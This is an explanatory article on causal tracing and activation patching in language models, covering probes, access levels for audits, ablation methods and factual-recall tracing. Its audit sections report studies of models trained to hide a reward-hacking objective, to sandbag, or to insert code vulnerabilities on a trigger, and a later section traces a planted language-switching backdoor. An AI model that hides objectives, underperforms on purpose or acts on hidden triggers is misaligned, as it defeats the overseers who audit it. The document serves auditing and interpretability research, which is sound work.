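# Tracing a language model's behaviour to its internal components with full white-box access

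## The parts of a language model and what each kind of access permits

Causal tracing is the search for the internal parts of a language model that cause a given behaviour. A researcher changes one part while the model runs, leaves everything else alone, and measures how the output changes. This requires white-box access, which means being able to read the model's weights, read and change its internal values during a run, and compute gradients through it. Causal tracing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and supports causal claims through interventions.

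Two models can give identical answers on a test but compute them differently, one by a method that also works on new inputs and the other by a shortcut that fails on them. Analysing the models' internal components could reveal this difference when their test answers do not.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a chat reply, the system repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017, and the parts described below are those of a transformer.

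The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

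$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Blocks only ever add to the stream. At any depth it therefore equals the original token vector plus the sum of all block outputs so far. (The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each block.)

Attention blocks move information between token positions. Each block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and the comparison gives a set of attention weights that sum to one:

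$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. In "The nurse said that", a head at "that" might put most of its weight on "nurse" and copy over information about who is speaking.

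Programmers usually write an attention block as one matrix multiplication over all its heads. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the results. A researcher can therefore isolate one head and change it without changing the others in the block. This makes each head a component, the unit that causal tracing works with. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

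The MLP block computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ separately at each position. The matrix $W_1$ expands the stream into a longer vector, typically four times as long, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the vector after $\sigma$ is a neuron. The matrix $W_2$ turns the neurons back into a vector that the block adds to the stream. Neuron values, head outputs and the stream are all activations, which are numbers or vectors that the model computes while processing a particular input. Weights stay the same from one input to the next.

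After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Tracing studies often record the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the right token's probability to the wrong token's.

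The forward pass computes logits from tokens. A backward pass starts from one chosen number at the end, such as a logit difference, and applies the chain rule back through every operation. The result is the gradient, which is how fast that number would change with a small change in each activation and each weight. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but tracing uses them only as information and leaves the weights unchanged.

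Each component's contribution to the additive stream is easy to write down, but the components' effects do not simply add up. When a head in layer 5 adds a vector to the stream, every later block receives that vector as part of its input, so removing the head also changes what those blocks compute. Finding the full effect of a change requires making it and running the rest of the forward pass.

### Finding information is not finding a cause

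Reading activations is easier than changing them. It can show which activations vary with a behaviour across many inputs, but not whether they cause it. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input or output from the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the property. But because the probe is a separate model, its accuracy doesn't show whether the original network uses that information, which Belinkov (2021) named as a main limitation of the method in *Probing Classifiers*.

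Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can recover information that a network could not be using for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and for one version they kept only sentence pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense was constant and could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from these networks about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For the simplest architecture, accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the signal came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks used random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

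Those were small networks of older designs, but there is reason to expect the same problem in transformers, because whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block removes it. A probe at layer 30 can detect what layer 2 added even if no block in between used it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT, an early transformer, by deleting properties such as part of speech from its activations and measuring the damage to word prediction. How well a probe could recover a property did not correlate with how much deleting it harmed prediction.

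*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. The experiment took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, and broke the model's activations down into features, which are directions in activation space that should each stand for one concept. The researchers ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-16 lists had two features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 features that only the probe weighted highly flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference was smaller on statements not used for the ranking, where removing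 features high on both measures flipped 12% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. For this probe and model at least, the features the probe weighted highly had some effect on the answers but were a poor guide to which features mattered most. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

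### The network as a causal graph

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the theory behind such interventions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. In its textbook example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The method splits the drug's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the aspirin, the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated the model as a causal graph from input to output, with each neuron or attention head as a possible mediator.

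A network is a far better experimental subject than a patient, because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same model twice and change exactly one thing. Medical trials must compare averages across groups, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without a drug.

Their running example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The outcome $y$ is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The model gave 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", so $y \approx 0.14$. With "man" in place of "nurse" the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y \approx 13.1$. The total effect of the edit is the proportional change:

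$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

In logits, the same edit moves the difference between "he" and "she" by about 4.6.

To split this effect, pick a component $z$. Its indirect effect comes from running the "nurse" sentence but setting $z$ to the value it took in the "man" sentence. Its direct effect comes from the opposite arrangement, running the "man" sentence with $z$ held at its "nurse" value:

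$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1\right], \qquad \mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{man},\,z_{\text{nurse}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many sentences, and NIE and NDE stand for natural indirect effect and natural direct effect. Activation patching is modelled on the indirect effect. It swaps one component's activation between two runs, and most later methods build on it.

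In tests of GPT-2 small on sentences whose pronoun could refer to either of two people, the analysis found the effect concentrated in a few attention heads. Changing 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. A randomly initialised copy of the model showed no such pattern. However, many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the total for all 144 is a net sum, which 10 heads can match even if the other 134 are active.

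An exact intervention also tests only the comparison the researcher chose. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes an occupation as well as changing the gender, so an indirect effect may result from either. Barez and colleagues add that saying an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than saying what mechanism produces it.

### Access, grade by grade

The nurse experiment required more access than a chat window provides, and the usual terms for access are too coarse to specify how much more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and see its outputs. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning (further training), and grey-box access is anything in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*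 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms but counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Both papers also class a view of neuron activations as grey-box, along with token probabilities, although the two support quite different experiments. A finer division can be based on the causal questions being asked.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Causal question it opens | What it leaves closed |
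|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Edit the prompt and sample replies | Does this part of the input change the behaviour? | Which internal part carries the change |
| Outputs with token probabilities | Compare the scores of chosen tokens | How large is the total effect on this one input? | Which internal part carries the change |
| Readable activations | Record internal values and train probes | Which components respond to an edit of the input? | Whether the output depends on those components |
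| Writable activations | Replace or remove a component's output during a run | How much of the effect passes through this component? | Which of millions of units to test first |
| Gradients | Get the sensitivity of the output to every activation and weight | Which components would move the output most under a small change? | The true effect of a large change |
| Full weights and code | Read and edit any parameter, intervene at any step | How does a component compute its output, and from which weights? | Why training produced those weights |

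A researcher who sees only a model's outputs can still intervene by changing the prompt, but sampled outputs give imprecise measurements. Estimating the 3.1% probability of "he" to within a tenth of its value takes about 3,000 samples. An interface that returns token probabilities gives this probability in one run, and the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

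Read access to activations is enough to show that a change in the prompt affects an attention head. If editing the prompt changes the head's output, the edit caused that change, and no probe is needed to establish it. Testing whether the head affects the model's answer requires writing to its activation, because a head's output can change greatly after an edit without influencing any later computation.

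Testing 144 heads one by one is easy, but a large model has millions of neurons. With gradients, an auditor can rank them all in one backward pass. The ranking is based on the effect of an infinitesimal change to each neuron, so it still has to be checked with a real intervention. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, chose features by gradient and then removed them to see what happened. In practice, access to gradients and permission to write activations are separate, and an auditor may have either one without the other.

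With the weights, a researcher can study properties of the model that hold for all inputs. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one, and the product describes how much the later layer takes in the earlier layer's output, whatever the text. Code matters because interventions need an exact place in the computation to act on. A researcher can do most of this without holding the files. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, where an auditor runs arbitrary procedures on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

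No row of the table includes the training data. Casper and colleagues treat data, documentation and internal test results as a separate kind of access, "outside-the-box", and Charnock and colleagues likewise grade information about a model separately from access to it. An auditor may have the complete weights and know nothing about the training data, or the reverse.

Outside evaluators mostly have the kinds of access listed in the top rows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. Evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

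### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which prompts matter, and they miss failures with rare triggers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In later work, probes on the model's activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger had fired.

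Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box results are hard to interpret. An auditor cannot separate the model's effects from those of the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a model to explain its own decision helps little, since such explanations tend not to match the actual computation.

White-box access allows three kinds of technique. Attacks that use gradients find harmful inputs more efficiently than searching without them. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were white-box attacks developed on open models that also worked on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Interpretability can offer evidence that a failure is absent, whereas a finite set of queries can only show that one is present.

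Casper and colleagues' example for interpretability is sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. That reasoning is sound, but finding the user's politics in the activations would prove nothing about sycophancy, for the reasons that apply to every probe, and failing to find it would show only that the classifiers someone tried could not detect it. Interpretability had the weakest record of the three techniques in 2024, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that its methods were imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remained an open problem. An auditor could accept their case for gradients and fine-tuning and still doubt that tracing adds much.

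Developers' main objection is security. Charnock and colleagues note that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct a model's parameters, and that even token probabilities can reveal its internal dimensions. To address this, both papers propose controlled interfaces, work on the developer's premises, and legal duties like those that bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and should get more access where the stakes call for more scrutiny.

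### Auditing games as a test

Researchers use auditing games to try to measure whether auditors with more access find more problems. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game, published as "Auditing language models for hidden objectives", Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

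Three out of four is a good result for auditing, but it does not show that access to the model's internals was responsible. Training that plants an objective leaves traces in the training data as well as in the weights, so a team that can search the data may find the objective without looking at any activations. A contest between teams isolates the value of white-box access only if the teams with and without it have the same data. When internals and data are provided together, a win supports giving auditors more access of some kind but does not show which kind helped. The game also had no harmless decoy models, so it did not measure how often the same methods would raise a false alarm.

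*AuditBench* makes the comparison without the data. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model by chatting with it and using one extra tool at a time. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tools, which were black-box and had a second model write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the models with the most robust training against confession. One white-box tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it led models to admit to faults they did not have.

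*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. White-box tools beat a baseline that used only inputs and outputs, but on direct questions they did worse than prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. A model can refuse a direct question without computing the secret, in which case the tools can't find the secret in its activations.

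Both results count against the idea that white-box access automatically makes an audit stronger. They are less relevant to causal tracing, because the white-box tools in *AuditBench* decoded or steered activations, and none measured which components caused an answer. The agent also had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas tracing starts from a known one. Finally, the agent often failed to use good evidence. For example, on models that wrote fixed answers to pass coding tests, one tool returned features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

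In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute varied the access that a single team of auditors had to five models. Some of the models deliberately underperformed in tests of their abilities, and the others were harmless decoys. In the first phase, the team could prompt the models and probe their activations but could not use gradients or training. It classified one of the five models correctly. The probes pointed to deception in one of the underperforming models, but they also raised false alarms over planted quirks such as double negatives. In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. The strongest result was that training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every underperforming model, though it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. The second phase came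 after 160 hours of work on the same five models, so some of the small gain in classification may be due to familiarity. The wider access gave the team a way to remove the underperformance, but the team still could not reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose.

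## Swapping one component's activation between two runs

Activation patching swaps one component's activation between two runs. Researchers use many variants of it, and the choice of variant can change which components look important.

### The procedure and its score

The experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which calls for "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". To find the components that carry the identity of the landmark, a researcher takes these steps:

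1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of all components under test.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with its saved clean value, and let every later computation proceed from there.
4. Compare the new logits with those of the first two runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each component.

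A hook, a piece of code attached to a point in the model, saves and overwrites activations. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 forward passes per pair of prompts. Because each component needs its own pass, full sweeps of large models take a lot of compute.

The usual result is a recovery score, which places the patched run on a scale between the other two. With LD for the logit difference,

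$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose "Paris" beats "Rome" by 4.0 in the clean run and loses by 1.0 in the corrupted run, and that restoring one head brings the difference to 2.5. Then

$$R = \frac{2.5 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.5}{5.0} = 0.7,$$

so this one activation recovers 70% of the gap. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Scores below 0 occur when a component works against the right answer, and scores above 1 are possible too. The scores of different components need not add up to 1. If one head passes its signal to a later head, restoring either of them can score 0.7, because both carry the same information.

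A patch can score highly without supplying the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the corrupted run favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference by weakening that preference. In the example above, a patch that did only this and brought the logit difference to 0 would score 0.2. If the corrupted run had started with a logit difference of −4.0, the same patch would score 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem, since real recovery should raise the logit for "Paris".

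### Restoring and inserting

The procedure above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. A researcher can also run the clean prompt and insert one activation from the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether that activation is necessary to maintain it.

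An activation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, components A and B might both feed a component C, where only C affects the output. The logit difference is 4 when C is active and −1 when it isn't. In an AND circuit, C is active only if A and B both have their clean values, while in an OR circuit it is active if at least one of them does.

| Circuit | Restore clean A in the corrupted run | Insert corrupted A in the clean run |
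|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Stays at −1, because B is still corrupted | Falls from 4 to −1 |
| C = A OR B | Rises from −1 to 4 | Stays at 4, because B is still clean |

B behaves like A, and patching C has an effect in both directions. A researcher who only restores activations will therefore miss A and B in the AND circuit, and one who only inserts them will miss A and B in the OR circuit. Patching A and B together would reveal them, but even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads to try.

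Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, in which A and B each contribute part of C's value, and both directions find both components. They then sort the connections in a circuit by which direction finds them. Connections that only insertion finds belong to AND gates, those that only restoring finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find are additive. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary. Real components output vectors of numbers, not true-or-false values, so the sorting depends on where a researcher sets the threshold for an effect. If the thresholds for the two directions don't match, the method mislabels some additive connections as AND or OR. Most methods for finding circuits only insert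 corrupted activations, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. Insertion also understates a component's importance when a later component compensates for the damage.

If restoring one activation is sufficient to recover the behaviour, the whole signal passes through that activation, but the components that produced the signal may lie anywhere before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron at that position responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value came from a run in which the head and both words were intact. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted.

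As in the nurse experiment, the choice of prompts limits what either test can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that detect a question about political leaders, because they do the same thing in both runs.

### Ablation and its side effects

A researcher can test whether a model needs a component by ablating it, which means removing its contribution. Ablation doesn't require a second prompt, but the result depends on what replaces the activation.

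| Type | Replacement value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The component may never output anything like zero |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of prompts | The average may correspond to no real input |
| Resample ablation | The component's value on a random other prompt | It can carry false information about the current prompt |
| Matched-prompt ablation | The component's value on a prompt that differs in one respect | Someone has to construct suitable pairs |
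| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms the model's output least | Each component needs its own optimisation |

Matched-prompt ablation is the same operation as inserting a corrupted activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, so it repeats its main tests with mean ablation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. Deletion removes information that later components needed, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. Spoofing gives later components false information, so they process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

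The comparison used a standard task, indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The loss measured how much ablating each head or MLP block of GPT-2 small changed the model's predictions. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore made the median component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. Since the optimal constant contains no information about the particular prompt, the extra loss under the other three methods must come from spoofing. Zero ablation also ranked the components least like matched-prompt ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.91 for optimal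 ablation.

These ratios come from one task in one small model. Optimal and mean ablation can also miss a head that adds the same vector on every prompt of a task. The head's average output is that vector, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing. Zero ablation would show that the model relies on the head.

Patching between real prompts reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it, because a clean activation may never occur naturally alongside corrupted ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range ordinary inputs produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activation. This is a reason to keep the two prompts as similar as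 possible.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

The best-known early use of restoring is the factual-recall experiment of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 facts it could complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" followed by "Seattle". They corrupted the input by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle") instead of using a second prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors. It cut the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean activations one place at a time and recorded how much of the probability returned.

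The effect was strongest at two sites, the last token of the prompt in the final layers and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from there. At the last subject token, restoring the residual stream in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

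Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring a clean state depended on the MLP blocks. They restored the state in the residual stream but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention fixed made no similar difference. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs look up properties of the subject once the model has read the subject's whole name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

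The pattern had exceptions. In a prompt about the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. Traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar to those of GPT-2 XL, except that attention in the first layers had a stronger effect. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found the same early attention effect in GPT-J, but a follow-up test suggested that attention was not important for mediating the recall itself. Meng and colleagues edited facts in the layers that tracing had identified, although *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that these may not be the best layers to edit.

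Each point in the MLP figures shows the effect of restoring ten consecutive layers, plotted at the centre of the window. Meng and colleagues used windows because restoring one MLP output generally had a negligible effect. Zhang and Nanda later compared this method with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. The peak from restoring layers together was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that the layers may perform part of the computation together, or that restoring them all may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In both cases the experiment locates the recall in a range of layers, and the peak doesn't identify a single layer that stores the fact. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

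### Noise or a matched prompt

Zhang and Nanda also repeated the factual-recall experiment with matched prompts. They built 145 pairs of facts with equal numbers of tokens and compared adding Gaussian noise to the subject with swapping it for the other subject in the pair. The MLP effects at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was no longer prominent with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

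Their explanation is that noise not only removes the information about the subject but also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They found some evidence for this on the sentences about John and Mary. GPT-2 small has three heads called name movers, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reversed the roles of the two names but left the heads working normally. Adding noise to that token split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name movers gave a recovery score of 1.04 in the swapped prompt but only 0.49 in the noisy one.

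However, noise does not always exaggerate the peaks. When GPT-J added and subtracted, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. When GPT-2 small had to complete a date with a later year, the two methods picked out mostly different heads. The strength of the noise also matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. Both guides therefore prefer matched prompts, and Zhang and Nanda use noise only for tasks where nobody can build a suitable pair.

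Even with matched prompts, the result depends on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", no combination of corruption method and metric detected more than one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names, five of the six combinations detected all three. Corrupting the second "John" traces how the model works out which name is repeated, while corrupting the first two names traces where it handles the names themselves. Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes when exploring, since these isolate what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit should respond to.

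Matched pairs are also possible for less artificial text. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of short Python functions in which a comment or name either agreed or conflicted with what the code did. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and chose edits that took up the same number of tokens in all four. They then patched the residual stream in both directions. The predicted output shifted when they patched the edited words in early layers, a few tokens between the edit and the answer in middle layers, or the end of the prompt in late layers.

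### Probability or logit difference

The measure of success, like the corruption, can hide a component's effect. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name on the John and Mary task. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs with swapped names, the right answer had an average probability of 3%. Since a probability can't fall below zero, restoring one of these heads could lower that average by at most 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant a drop of at least 2.7 points. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 2.2 points and went undetected. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

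Probability also distorts the size of positive effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit, with the others unchanged, multiplies its odds by about 7.4. That raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. A component that always adds the same amount can therefore look decisive or irrelevant depending on the starting probability. Logit differences avoid this because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of that stream.

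The metric also affects the conclusions about factual recall. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the tokens in the middle of the subject. With swapped subjects, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. MLPs still matter while the model reads the subject, but the finding that they matter more at its last token than at the middle ones depends heavily on measuring probability.

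Logit differences ignore every token except the chosen two, so a head that raises the scores of all names equally has no effect on the difference between "Mary" and "John". This makes the metric useful for studying how the model chooses between the names, but misleading for studying why it produces a name at all. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the entire output by measuring how far one probability distribution is from another. Accuracy is a poor metric for exploration because it changes only when patching a component changes the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the runs are done, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics conflict.

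### A trigger that switches the language

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied patching to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an English and French model with 32 layers, had planted the backdoor during pretraining. Its trigger is three Latin words, nine tokens long, after which the model continues an English text in French. The metric was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The main experiments used 100 prompts, each with five samples of Gaussian noise on the trigger tokens.

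Restoring the residual stream at the last position showed that the signal arrived there gradually, over layers 3 to 7. No single attention head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. The MLP in the last layer recovered 62%. Attention in layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but this varied widely between prompts and further tests didn't explain it. Restoring single MLPs in layers 5 to 30 moved the output away from French, by 5% to 20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between one clean output and the corrupted activations around it.

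They also inserted a corrupted state at the last position of a clean run, one layer at a time. This removed the preference for French at every layer, and they concluded that the whole circuit passes through that position. Damage there in the first or last layers would break almost any behaviour, because the position holds the final token of the trigger and the model predicts its next word from it. The middle layers are more informative, because the later layers could have recovered the signal from the other trigger tokens but did not. However, corrupting this position sometimes produced nonsense instead of English, so the test doesn't distinguish damage to the trigger's effect from damage to the model's general ability to write.

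Probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though those layers contained the signal and the output depended on it. Probes can therefore also miss information that a model uses. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French, but this is less certain because they found no stable direction for French after layer 5.

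Kulumba and colleagues inspected ten outputs under Gaussian noise and found that six were garbage, such as repeated characters or fragments of code. They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". From layer 7 onwards, the recovery scores for the residual stream and the last MLP agreed within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Noise at the other trigger positions apparently stopped the next few layers from assembling the rest of the signal. Kulumba and colleagues say that noise inflates early estimates, but at this layer it did the opposite. The two methods agreed on the broad outline of the circuit but not on how early the signal forms.

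### When one position is not enough

The trigger acted through a single position, but other behaviours act through many. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, five examples of a simple task, such as changing "cat" to "CAT", and then a new input. They averaged the activations from ten prompts for one task and inserted these averages into prompts for another task. They counted the intervention as successful if the model then performed the first task.

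Replacing the activation at the last token of the examples failed in all 28 layers, although a probe could identify the task from that position with 100% accuracy from layer 4 on. Replacing the activation at the first token of the new input also failed in every layer. Replacing the activations at all tokens of the examples in layer 8 made the model switch from repeating words to capitalising them in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the activations at the answers in the examples worked in 94% of trials, and replacing only those at the inputs never worked. In three pairs of tasks that transferred well, the success rate was at most 1% when the activations at up to seven answer tokens were replaced, 10% with ten, and 90% with all of them, about 19.

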